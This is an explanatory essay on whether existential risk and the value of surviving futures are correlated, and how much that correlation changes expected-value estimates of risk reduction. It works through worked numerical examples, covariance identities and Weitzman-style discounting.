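# Correlation between existential risk and the value of the futures that survive

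## What does it mean to treat risk and value as independent?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys nearly all the value the future could have had. Philosophers and economists want to know how much good people would do by making one less likely. The answer depends on the level of risk and the value of the future at stake. In most estimates, the author chooses these separately and then combines them. This works well enough if knowing how dangerous a future is doesn't help us predict how good it is. But safe futures may tend to be better or worse than dangerous ones, and in either case choosing the two separately can give the wrong total.

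Imagine two civilizations, one open and one guarded. The open civilization is rich, free and inventive, and has ten times as much good per century as the guarded one. But its inventions include weapons that small groups can build, so it has a 20% chance of destroying itself each century. The guarded civilization is stagnant. Its people live modestly under rules that rarely change, but its chance of destruction is only 0.1% per century.

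The guarded civilization contributes more to the expected value of the future, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Each century of the open civilization is ten times as valuable, but it can expect to complete only four more centuries, while the guarded one can expect to complete 999. If a guarded century counts as one unit of value, the open civilization's future is worth 40 units and the guarded civilization's is worth 999. For the two futures to be equally valuable, an open century would have to be worth about 250 guarded ones.

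The comparison uses two quantities. The hazard rate is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given period, such as a century, if none has happened before. Value per period is how much good a civilization produces in a period if it still exists then.

### The simple model

The arithmetic comes from a model that Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits to the philosopher Toby Ord and to Tom Adamczewski. Every century has the same value v and the same risk r, and a catastrophe brings all value to an end. Humanity gets through the coming century with probability 1 − r, through the next two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Each century adds v only if humanity gets through it, so the expected value of the future is

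V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The last step sums a geometric series. At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth 4v, and at 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks unchanged. This raises the probability of surviving the century by fr. If humanity survives, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The expected gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving the risk gains half a century's value whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and eliminating this century's risk gains only v.

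This result is odd because people normally do more about likely dangers than unlikely ones. In a summary for the Global Priorities Institute, Riley Harris explains the intuition behind Thorstad's argument. If the risk is high, the future is probably short, so there is less to save. If the risk is low, halving it reduces the probability of catastrophe only slightly.

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad uses this model to argue that high existential risk does not by itself make mitigation more valuable, and that under many assumptions it makes mitigation less valuable. If we compare equal absolute cuts, for instance, taking one percentage point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05v, while taking one point off a 2% risk is worth 0.5v. Many people who think that reducing existential risk has astronomical value also think that the risk is very high, which may seem to strengthen their case.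 Ord put it at one in six by 2100, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by that date.

Growth makes the effect stronger. If the value of a century rises in proportion to its number, so that the tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as the first, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% per century and 50v when it is 0.2%. If value rises with the square of the number, the same cut is worth 4.5v at the higher risk and 49,950v at the lower one. This is because growth puts most of the value in distant centuries, which a civilization facing high risk is unlikely to reach. Assuming that one action can lower the risk in every century doesn't help much. With a 20% risk and no growth, a lasting 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and a lasting 90% cut is worth 45 centuries.

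On Thorstad's analysis, the value of reducing risk can still be astronomical under the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a lasting low level if humanity gets through the present period. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the perils last two centuries, with a 20% risk in each, and the risk afterwards is 0.1% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving it. Humanity then has a 0.8 chance of surviving the second century and reaching a future worth 999v, so the cut is worth about 0.02 × 0.8 × 999v, or 16v. With a later risk of 0.01%, it is worth about 160v. But if the perils last fifty centuries, the value falls back to 0.1v, because humanity is very unlikely to survive them all whatever happens now. Thorstad doubts the hypothesis in the form this argument needs,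 because pessimists think risk is high due to destructive technology, and future technology will presumably be more powerful still.

### Where independence enters

The algebra so far doesn't depend on any correlation between v and r, because both are fixed numbers. Someone who is unsure of both assumes independence when they replace each with an estimate made separately from the other.

*The expected value of the long-term future* (2018), which Adamczewski wrote as Thomas M. Sittler, is unusually explicit about assuming independence. It first defines the value of the future in any possible world as the number of beings alive at each time multiplied by the average value of their lives, summed over all times. It calls this expression intractable and makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that population before extinction does not depend on when extinction comes, so a world with a century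 left is as populous as a world with a million years left. The second is that population and quality of life are independent across possible worlds. Together, these assumptions reduce the expected value of the future to a sum over all times t of the probability of reaching t, multiplied by the expected population and the expected quality of life at t.

Adamczewski's formula defines population and quality as expectations *given that* humanity reaches t. Read strictly, this means the probability of reaching t times the expected population if humanity reaches t equals the expected population at t, however strongly survival and population are correlated. This equality can fail if an author takes the population figure from a general forecast that ignores survival, or raises the probability of survival without updating the population figure. The definition does not justify multiplying expected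 population by expected quality, which still needs the second assumption.

Adamczewski also expects the assumptions to fail in some cases. If humanity settles other stars, a disaster in one place no longer reaches everyone, so large populations coincide with low risk and the basic formula gives too low a value. Technology can also link population size to quality of life, because it can support more people while giving those who control it better lives. He thinks approximate independence is plausible outside space settlement. He concludes that a model without the assumptions would be hard to solve on paper and would need a computer simulation. But he gives only brief reasons for expecting a weak link between risk and population, and his exception for space settlement is large, because many authors expect most of the future's value to lie there.

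A 2023 report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Arvo Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, shows how large the exception might be. Muñoz Morán extends the simple model from centuries to years and lets risk and value change over time. He combines four risk curves (constant risk, a time of perils, two separate perilous periods, and a risk that decays smoothly) with five value curves (constant, linear, quadratic, cubic, and a logistic curve that climbs steeply and then levels off at a cap). Cubic growth is a common way to model a civilization that spreads through space in all directions. For each of the twenty combinations, he calculates how much a given cut in extinction risk is worth.

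The table shows some of Muñoz Morán's results for an action that reduces extinction risk by a relative 0.01% for five years. The unit is one year of the world at its 2023 value, which he describes as roughly eight billion people at an average of 0.85 quality-adjusted life years each.

| How value develops | Constant risk | Time of perils |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0089 |
| Linear growth | 0.0027 | 0.91 |
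| Quadratic growth | 0.025 | 182 |
| Cubic growth | 0.34 | 54,600 |
| Logistic growth | 180 | 8,620 |

With constant risk and constant value, the action is worth a little over four hours of the present world. Switching to a time of perils while value stays constant raises that to about three days, an 18-fold gain. Switching to cubic growth while risk stays constant raises it to about four months, a nearly 700-fold gain. Making both changes raises the value about 110 million times, to 54,600 years, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give an increase of only about 12,000 times. The combined gain is so much larger because cubic growth adds little if civilization will probably end before value has grown much, and a long safe period is worth much less if every year in it is only as valuable as 2023.

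Within the time of perils, the cubic figure is about 6 million times the constant one. Muñoz Morán gives 11 million in his list of takeaways, but his table does not support that number. The logistic row fits the same explanation. Logistic growth comes early, so under constant risk its figure is more than 500 times the cubic one, but when later risk is low, cubic growth has time to overtake it.

The vast values therefore occur where low later risk is combined with fast growth. Muñoz Morán assigns no probability to that combination and leaves it to later work to decide how much credence each scenario deserves. Suppose a reader gives the time of perils a probability of one half and cubic growth a probability of one tenth. If the reader treats the two as independent, the combination has a probability of one twentieth, and its cell, which dominates the total, contributes 2,730 years to the expected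 value of the action. But those two probabilities are compatible with any probability for the combination from zero to one tenth, so the contribution could be anything from zero to 5,460 years. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a shorter version of the report, emphasises that the vast values appear only in certain scenarios, each with many assumptions of its own. One could add that it matters whether those assumptions tend to be true together.

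Even the largest figure assumes only modest safety after the perils. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, points out that the default risk after the perils is 1 in 10,000 per year. At that rate the chance of lasting another million years is about 10⁻⁴³, so this assumption nearly rules out a long-lived advanced civilization. The objection matters because, under cubic growth, the value of a future with constant risk varies roughly with the inverse fourth power of that risk. A tenfold lower risk after the perils would therefore make the safe period about 10,000 times as valuable, compared with ten times if annual value stayed constant.

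### Survival multiplied by flourishing

In a more recent model, from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill and Philip Trammell write the expected value of the future as S × F. Surviving, or S, is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens this century. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. If S is 80% and F is 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the value of the best feasible one.

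Multiplying two uncertain things looks like a textbook case of assuming independence, but here it is not. The expected value of anything equals the probability of survival times its expected value given survival, plus the probability of catastrophe times its expected value given catastrophe. MacAskill and Trammell define catastrophe so that the second part is close to zero. What remains is S × F, and it holds however strongly safety and value are related, because F already describes the worlds that survive. (Their full derivation adds a condition about survival in later centuries, to which the argument returns below.)

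Extending one of their examples shows how much the condition matters. The world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and, if it survives, a future worth 19% of the best. A badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. Overall survival is 80%, and the plain average of 19% and 1% is 10%. Multiplying the two gives a total of 8%, which is too low because well-run worlds survive more often and so make up more than half of the survivors. The average among survivors is about 12%, and using that as F instead of the plain average gives the correct total of 9.6%.

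Authors do not always state the condition. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen says that he uses "the value of the future" as shorthand for its value given that humanity survives. A reader who mistook this conditional value for an unconditional one would give too little weight to the risk of extinction, and a reader who mistook an unconditional value for a conditional one would count that risk twice.

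Independence becomes an assumption when somebody changes one factor and holds the other fixed. Suppose an effort raises S by one percentage point. Anyone who values the gain at one hundredth of F assumes that the extra surviving worlds are as good, on average, as the worlds that would have survived anyway, and that the effort doesn't change how good any of them are. Neither assumption follows from the identity. MacAskill and Trammell similarly assume that nobody can affect the chance of surviving later centuries, given survival in this one, and that this chance is the same for all the actions they compare, which lets them drop it from the formula as a constant. This is a strong assumption, since a safety institution founded now might well outlast the century. They also assume that F is positive. If the average surviving future were worse than nothing, raising S would do harm.

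### Correlation over time, across worlds and across actions

The claim that safety and value are correlated could mean several different things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

Hazard and value can be correlated over time within a single history if they change together as the centuries pass. In the upper part of Muñoz Morán's table, later years are both safer and better. But a civilization may also grow richer without growing safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn, where most are white or grey but a black one would probably end civilization. Each draw could bring both more wealth and a new chance of a black ball. Adamczewski calculates that if reaching technological maturity takes 500 separate inventions and each carries a 1% risk of extinction, the chance of getting there is below 1%.

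A correlation across possible worlds reflects our uncertainty about which world we are in. If we are equally likely to belong to the open or the guarded civilization, the average value of our future is about 520 units. If the richer civilization were also the safer one, with the same two hazards and the same two values per century, the average would be nearly 5,000. The proper measure of such effects is covariance, which describes how much two uncertain quantities vary together and is zero when they are independent.

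A correlation across worlds can look like a trend over time. Neither civilization in the example ever changes, and the average hazard across the two is about 10% this century. If humanity still exists ten centuries from now, it is most likely the guarded civilization, so the average hazard given survival will be about 2%. A forecaster who plotted these averages would see risk falling steeply, as if humanity were emerging from a time of perils, and value per century falling from 5.5 units to about 1.9. Both averages fall only because the dangerous civilization will probably have gone extinct by then.

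Risk and value can be correlated across actions because some measures change both the risk of catastrophe and the value of the future. Adamczewski, drawing on Ord, notes that halving this century's risk might mean giving up new technologies or living under much heavier surveillance. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, splits the effect of an action into its existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, and its trajectory impact, which comes from changing the value of the future if no catastrophe happens. Its example is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero but reduce the value of civilization at all future times by 5%. If a surviving future without the government is worth 100, the existential impact is a gain of 1 and the trajectory impact is a loss of 5, so the government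 lowers the expected value of the future from 99 to 95.

That result goes against Bostrom's Maxipok rule of thumb, which is to maximize the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. An agent who followed the rule strictly would choose the world government.

These correlations can have opposite signs. Well-run worlds might be both safer and better than badly run ones, even if every safety measure available to a particular world would reduce its freedom or wealth. Similarly, people in hospital are sicker than people outside, but we can't infer that going to hospital makes people sick. So even if safe worlds tend to be good, making a world safer may not make it better.

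### When the definition creates the correlation

One kind of correlation between risk and value follows from the definition of existential risk alone. Bostrom's definition, which Thorstad quotes, covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second part includes futures in which people survive, perhaps for a very long time, but lose nearly everything they might have achieved.

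There are good reasons for the wide definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) finds that a definition based on extinction alone leaves out cases that worry researchers just as much. A nuclear war might reduce humanity to subsistence with no recovery, or an oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. She therefore examines definitions based on lost value, including one in which an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential risk and existential hope*, had already proposed a definition based on expected value.

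If every sufficiently bad future counts as a catastrophe, then futures without a catastrophe are good by definition, and a finding that safe futures tend to be good partly restates that definition. Take a hundred equally likely futures. Twenty end in extinction, twenty fall under a permanent dictatorship and are worth 2% of the best feasible future, and sixty are worth 50%. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, S is 80% and F is 38%. If the dictatorships count too, S falls to 60% and F rises to 50%, even though the futures are the same and their expected value is about 30% in both cases.

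The choice of definition can even reverse the sign of the correlation. A dictatorship might prevent extinction by watching everyone closely. Under the narrow definition, that future is safe but has little value, so it is evidence that safety and value are negatively correlated. Under the wide definition, the dictatorship is a catastrophe that has already happened, so it doesn't count as a safe future.

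A reader's comment on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that accompanied MacAskill and Assadi's essay, shows how broad the term "existential catastrophe" can become. The post is about lock-in, an event after which certain values, institutions or holders of power stay in place indefinitely. The commenter suggests that most changes with predictable effects on the long-run future would leave it less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise be, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. If so, Maxipok would cover nearly everything that matters about the long-run future, but largely because the term would include most ways the future could fall short.

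The solution is to set a low threshold for existential catastrophe and keep it fixed. MacAskill and Trammell define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of a person's probability distribution over how good the future will be. On a scale where that future scores 100%, they count an outcome as nearly worthless if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Unless otherwise noted, existential catastrophe below means extinction or a near-total loss of value of about this severity. This includes a permanent dictatorship that loses almost all of the future's potential value, but one that keeps a tenth or a half of it counts as a surviving world with a poor future. The definition therefore leaves open whether safe worlds tend to have poor futures.

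## How much can a correlation change the expected value?

If safe worlds do tend to have poor futures, an identity in probability theory gives the size of the error from ignoring it. For any two uncertain quantities X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of (X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y]), where E means the expected value. It is positive if X tends to be above its average when Y is above its own, and negative if X tends to be below.

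In the simple model, this century and all later ones are together worth v/r if humanity gets through this one. If we are unsure of both numbers, the identity gives

E[v/r] = E[v] × E[1/r] + Cov(v, 1/r).

Anyone who estimates the two factors separately and multiplies them leaves out the last term. (Before we know whether humanity will survive this century, the future is worth v(1 − r)/r. That equals v/r − v, so its expectation is lower by E[v].)

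An example with made-up numbers shows how large the missing term can be. In it, humanity is equally likely to live in a safe type of world, with the guarded civilization's risk of 0.1% per century, or a risky type, with the open civilization's 20%. As before, humanity can expect to complete 999 more centuries in the safe type and 4 in the risky type. The mean value per century across the two types is always 1.

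| Value per century in the safe type | Value per century in the risky type | Expected value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 501.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | about 54 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | about 949 |

The average number of centuries is 501.5, so separate estimates put the future's value at 501.5 in every row. This is correct only in the first row, where the covariance is zero. The covariance is about −448 in the second row, which makes the future worth roughly a ninth of that estimate, and about +448 in the third, which makes it worth nearly twice that estimate.

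In this example, correlation can lower the expected value by a larger factor than it can raise it. If no century has negative value, the expected value lies between 4 and 999, because it is an average of the two types' expected lengths, weighted by how much of the value per century each type has. A positive correlation can at most double the estimate of 501.5, while a negative one can divide it by up to 125. This asymmetry depends on the safe type being fairly likely. If its probability were only 1%, estimating risk and value per century separately would give about 14, and a positive correlation could raise that about 70-fold.

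Even when v is certain, people can make a different mistake by using the average risk instead of the average of 1/r. The average risk in the example is about 10% per century, and a world with that risk can expect to complete only 9 more centuries.

### The safest worlds count most

When both types have the same value per century, the safe type supplies 99.6% of the expected value of the future. It would supply more than half even if its probability were 0.5%. When a century of the safe type is worth a nineteenth as much as a century of the risky type, the safe type still supplies 93%.

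The expected value of the future therefore depends much more on how good life is in the safest worlds than in the others. Raising the safe type's value per century by 0.1 adds about 50 to the expected value, while the same increase for the risky type adds 0.2.

The effect is noticeable even when the possible risks are closer together. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum critique of Thorstad, compares the views of two economists. Nicholas Stern's figure for annual extinction risk is 0.1%, and Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. The critique points out that if we find the two equally credible, our own estimate should be much closer to Ng's. At 0.1% per year humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and at 0.01% about 10,000. The average is 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018% per year. Averaging the two risks instead would give 0.055%.

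With more extreme possibilities, the low-risk worlds account for almost all of the expected value. *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a constant catastrophe rate to estimate that humanity can expect another 8,200 years. Carl Shulman replies that this requires near certainty that civilization will never reach a stable, safe state. If it has a 50% chance of getting there, the expected lifespan is half as long as if it were sure to, which is still enormous. Another comment in the thread puts the risk in such a state at about one in a million per century. With that risk and a 50% chance of reaching safety, the expected lifespan rises from 8,200 years to about 50 million.

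Shulman's reasons for expecting low risk include cheap protection against pathogens, settlements in space, and AI systems that enforce treaties against war for billions of years. Some of these could also affect how good life is. The AI systems could keep the peace in a flourishing civilization or a miserable one. Since stable worlds make up nearly all of the expected future, an estimate of its value depends mostly on whether those worlds are more likely to be flourishing or miserable.

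Another commenter also recommends working out the size of the future at each possible level of risk and then averaging the sizes. The commenter says one could resist the result by being very confident that the risk is not extremely low, or by refusing to let small probabilities of vast futures determine everything, but thinks either response would need a stronger argument than the post contains.

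### Weitzman's result on discount rates

Economists know this effect from the study of interest rates. They usually value a future benefit less than the same benefit today, and the discount rate sets how quickly that value falls with time. At a constant rate r, a dollar at time t is worth exp(−rt) dollars now, where exp(−rt) is called the discount factor.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, asked what to do when nobody knows the right rate for the distant future. He had environmental problems such as climate change and radioactive waste in mind. Suppose scenario j has probability pⱼ and rate rⱼ. Weitzman argued that we should average the discount factors, not the rates, so a dollar at time t is worth

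A(t) = Σ pⱼ exp(−rⱼt).

The effective discount rate is the rate at which A(t) is shrinking at a given time. It equals the average of the possible rates, with scenario j weighted by pⱼ exp(−rⱼt)/A(t). High-rate scenarios lose weight fastest, so the effective rate falls over time and approaches the lowest possible rate. If each scenario's rate is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the rates, so it falls fastest when the rates of the scenarios that still have weight differ most.

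The same mathematics applies to extinction risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on economic growth and the risk from advanced AI, notes that adding a constant background hazard of extinction m is equivalent to raising the discount rate from ρ to ρ + m. Even someone who gives future welfare the same weight as present welfare, by setting ρ to zero, should discount at the rate m because future people may never exist.

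When the rates are hazards, the discount factor is the probability of surviving to time t, and Weitzman's weights are the probabilities of each scenario given survival to t. In the two-type example, a forecaster who used the average risk of about 10% per century would estimate a 0.5% chance that humanity lasts fifty centuries. The correct figure is about 48%, nearly all of it from the safe type.

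Averaging discount factors was controversial among economists. Christian Gollier showed that a similar argument, which compares costs and benefits at the future date instead of today, makes the effective rate rise towards the *highest* possible one. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). They assumed that people choose the best spending plan in each scenario, and weighted each scenario's probability by how much an extra unit of consumption is worth there. Both methods then give the same effective rate, which declines towards the lowest possible one. The conflict does not arise for extinction risk, because the overall probability of surviving to a date is the average of the survival probabilities in the possible worlds.

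But the weighting that resolved it also helps us think about correlation. We can multiply the probability of each type of world by its value per century, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. If the safe type has value 0.1 and the risky type 1.9, the adjusted probabilities are 5% and 95%. If we then treat every century as worth 1, the future is worth 0.05 × 999 + 0.95 × 4, or about 54, as before. The negative correlation has the same effect on the total as cutting the safe type's probability from 50% to 5%.

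Weitzman's original argument assumes that the investment's payoff is uncorrelated with the state of the world. He said in a footnote that dropping this assumption would complicate the mathematics without changing the basic point. He is right about the discount rate. If the payoff in each scenario is fixed and positive, the lowest-rate scenario still eventually dominates the expected present value, so the effective rate still approaches the lowest rate. But the present value of a distant payoff is then proportional to the payoff in that scenario. If safe worlds, which have the lowest rate, are a tenth as good as average, the far future is worth a tenth of what Weitzman's formula gives.

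Fast enough growth could reverse the ranking. Adamczewski, in a paper published as Sittler, notes that growth cancels risk when (1 − r)(1 + g) = 1, where g is growth per century. At a risk of 20%, that requires growth of 25% per century, a rate that world population far exceeded in the last hundred years. But he points out that known physics rules out endless exponential growth and allows cubic growth at best. A constant risk eventually outweighs cubic growth, so the lowest-risk worlds come to dominate.

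How strongly they dominate depends on the probability we give to hazards close to zero. The same problem arises outside economics. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Sozou about an animal that stores food without knowing how likely it is to lose it. The animal should weight each possible hazard by its probability. If the hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean k, in which hazards near zero are the most likely, the chance that the food is still there at time t is exactly 1/(1 + kt).

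Suppose we apply it to humanity with an average hazard of 10% per century. The chance of surviving a hundred centuries is then 9%, compared with about 0.005% if the hazard were known to be 10%. The expected lifespan is infinite, or about 138 centuries if we count only the next billion years, and half of those 138 come from survival beyond the first million years. Now suppose that each world's value per century is proportional to its hazard, with the average still 1, so that a world with half the risk has half the value per century. The future is then worth only 10 centuries, with or without the billion-year limit. The safest worlds no longer add extra value, because each world's lower value per century exactly cancels its longer life.

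### What a particular action changes

The correlation may affect the value of *reducing* risk quite differently. In the simple model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, whatever the risk is. The expected value of the cut is therefore f × E[v], which does not depend on the correlation.

If an action instead removes the same absolute amount of risk d in each type, its expected value is d × E[v/r]. A cut of 0.01 percentage points is worth about 0.050 if the types have equal value, 0.0055 if the safe type is worse, and 0.095 if the safe type is better. The correlation changes the expected value of this action by almost exactly the same proportion as it changes the expected value of the whole future.

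The table compares these with some other actions in the same example.

| Action | Both types worth 1 | Safe 0.1, risky 1.9 | Safe 1.9, risky 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% off this century's risk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percentage points off this century's risk | 0.050 | 0.0055 | 0.095 |
| 1 percentage point off this century's risk, in the risky type only | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.0025 |
| 10% off the risk for ten centuries | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
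| 10% off the risk in every century | 56 | 6.1 | 106 |

Real efforts could resemble any of the first three rows. An asteroid-warning telescope removes about the same absolute risk whether or not a world also has dangerous weapons. An inspection scheme that catches one in ten secret weapons programmes removes more risk where there are more programmes, so it is closer to a proportional cut. According to Adamczewski, Ord expects percentage points of risk to become much harder to remove when few are left, which favours the proportional model. Some efforts may work only where the danger is large, and for these the correlation has the opposite effect. If dangerous worlds are the good ones, such an effort is worth nearly twice as much as it would be if all worlds were equally good.

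The last two rows show what happens when the effect persists. *High risk, low reward* gives the value of a cut by a fraction f in every century as

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

The factor v/r applies again, so the correlation has its full effect. Cutting the risk permanently lengthens the expected lifespan by the same proportion in both types, which adds about 111 centuries in the safe type but only about half a century in the risky one. An institution that cuts risk by 10% for a thousand years and then collapses falls in between. In the safe type it adds almost exactly one century, since the risk is so low that the cut in each of the ten centuries adds about a tenth of a century. In the risky type it adds about half a century, because civilization will probably end before the institution does. The correlation changes the institution's value by only about a third in either direction. So the longer an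 action's effects last, the more we need to know about the quality of safe worlds before we can value the action.

### When present risk and later risk differ

A proportional cut escapes the correlation only because, in the simple model, this century's risk is also the risk in all later centuries. Under the time of perils hypothesis, these are separate quantities. Let r₁ be this century's risk, and let W be the value of this century and everything after it if humanity survives. A cut by a fraction f is now worth f × r₁W, and its expected value is

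f × E[r₁W] = f × (E[r₁] × E[W] + Cov(r₁, W)).

Reducing present risk is worth more when that risk is positively correlated with the value of the later future. Suppose the present risk, r₁, is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, and the later value, W, is equally likely to be 200 or 1,800. If the two are independent, reducing r₁ by a tenth is worth 11. It is worth about 18 if the higher risk always comes with the better future, and about 4 if it always comes with the worse one. The correlation might be positive if fast technological progress makes the present dangerous and the later future rich, or negative if bad government causes both the danger and the poor future.

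The length of the perils also affects which worlds matter most. For perils that last N centuries with a risk of r in each, *High risk, low reward* gives the main part of the action's value as f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_SAFE, where V_SAFE is the value of a future at the low risk that follows. If the perils last ten centuries, r(1 − r)⁹ peaks at about 0.039, when the risk is 10% per century. It is only about 0.001 when the risk is 0.1%, because there is little danger to remove, or 50%, because a later century will probably bring the catastrophe anyway. To value a cut in this century's risk, we therefore most need to know how good the later centuries would be in worlds that are moderately dangerous now and would be very safe afterwards.

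### Actions that change both risk and value

The examples so far leave the value of each century alone, but an action may change that too. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula for the split between existential impact and trajectory impact. Let x be the action and b a baseline in which the agent wastes the time or money. Pₓ is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens if the agent does x, and Kₓ is the expected value of the future given x and no catastrophe. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, the gain from the action is PₓKₓ − P_bK_b, which we can rewrite as

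(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first term, the existential impact, is the change in the probability of survival multiplied by the baseline quality of surviving futures. The second, the trajectory impact, is the change in that quality multiplied by the probability that humanity survives.

Suppose a safety measure raises the probability of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 82% but lowers the value of a surviving future from 50 to 49. The existential impact is 0.02 × 50, or 1. The trajectory impact is 0.82 × (−1), or −0.82. The net gain is 0.18, so the measure is barely worthwhile. It would do harm if it lowered the value of surviving futures by more than about 2.4%. In general, the largest acceptable fractional loss is 1 − P_b/Pₓ. In the world government example, this limit is only 1%, and the actual loss is 5%.

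The split depends on where we count the overlap between the two changes. In the example, the overlap is 0.02 × (−1), and the formula includes it in the trajectory impact. Including it in the existential impact instead would make the existential impact 0.98 and leave the total unchanged.

An action can have a negative trajectory impact without making any world worse. K is an average over the worlds that survive, so it also changes when an action changes *which* worlds survive. In the earlier example of two types with equal value per century, halving this century's risk in both raises survival from about 90% to 95%, with nearly all of the increase in the risky type. The average surviving future at the baseline is worth about 558, so the existential impact is about 28. But the total gain is only 0.5, so the trajectory impact must be about −27.5, even though no century has become less valuable.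 An analyst who calculated only the existential impact would overstate the benefit by a factor of 56. We can avoid this by calculating the gain in each type of world and then averaging the gains.

### What a correlation coefficient leaves out

The correlation coefficient between risk and value doesn't measure how much the values differ, because it is the covariance divided by both standard deviations and always lies between −1 and 1. If the safe type has value 0.95 and the risky type 1.05, the coefficient between value and expected length is −1, and the future loses 5% of its value. If the values are 0.1 and 1.9, the coefficient is still −1, but the loss is 89%.

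The usual correlation coefficient also measures the strength of a linear relation, and the expected length of the future is far from a linear function of risk. Suppose three types of world are equally likely, with risks of 0.1%, 10.1% and 20.1% per century. The middle type has a value of 2.8 per century and the other two have 0.1. The mean value is 1 per century, and the correlation between value and risk is zero. Multiplying the mean value by the mean expected length gives a future worth about 337, but the true figure is about 42, because the safest type has such a low value.

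A rare possibility can change the expected value a lot while barely changing the correlation coefficient. Suppose both types are worth 1 per century, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that every century is worth an extra 1,000. The future is worth about 1,500 if this chance lies entirely within the safe type, and about 506 if it lies entirely within the risky type. The coefficients between value per century and expected length are about +0.03 and −0.03, which most people would treat as no correlation.

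Such extreme values may be plausible. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi examine the idea that the best uses of resources produce over a thousand times as much value as most other likely uses. As evidence for very unequal values, they cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the felt intensity of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which is evidence against such inequality. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. If the idea is right, the expected value of the future depends heavily on whether the rare civilizations that use resources in the best way are also the ones that last.

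A future that is worse than nothing becomes worse the longer it lasts. MacAskill and Assadi show that this could make the expected value of survival negative if goodness has a low upper limit but badness grows with the resources devoted to it. With roughly 10²² star systems within reach, even a one-in-10²² chance that somebody uses them all to produce suffering could be enough. They treat this as a problem for the view that value has such a limit. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) considers more general ignorance about whether the long-term future is good on balance, and finds that a strong form of this ignorance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

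A safe world could still be bad on balance. Adamczewski thinks that people who control the future will probably have good lives, since they could end that future if their lives were bad. He expects lives not worth living to belong mainly to those without power. His present-day example is the 65 billion chickens that people killed for meat in 2016. A stable society could keep such an arrangement going for a very long time.

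In the two-type example, the total can turn negative even if the safe type is only slightly bad. If the safe type has a value of −0.1 per century and the risky type 2.1, the mean is still 1, but the expected value of the future is about −46. A 10% cut in this century's risk is still worth 0.1 on average, because the gain in the risky type outweighs the harm in the safe one. The same cut in every century is worth about −5, because most of the centuries it adds are bad.

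## Are civilizations that survive likely to be better ones?

A competent civilization is more likely to avoid catastrophe, and it will probably also build a better future if it survives. Governments that can agree to limit dangerous weapons can often agree on trade and borders too, and people who notice one danger early may also be quick to notice social and moral problems. If so, competence, cooperation and foresight would make a civilization both safer and better, and the civilizations that survive would tend to be the better ones.

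Fin Moorhouse takes a cautious form of this view in Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026). He imagines millions of civilizations at roughly our stage of technology. Catastrophe strikes some of them, and some fraction of the rest go on to have a mostly great future. Moorhouse is very unsure how large that fraction is, but he raises his estimate because it covers only survivors. Survival suggests competence, which he expects also makes a great future more likely.

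### How much survival reveals

By Bayes' theorem, survival multiplies the odds that a civilization is competent by the ratio of a competent civilization's chance of surviving to an incompetent one's. In the earlier example, competent and incompetent civilizations were equally likely, with a 2% and a 38% risk of catastrophe. The ratio is then 98/62, or about 1.6, so survival raises the probability of competence from 50% to 61%. If the two risks were 0.1% and 1%, the ratio would be about 1.009, and survival would be almost no evidence of competence.

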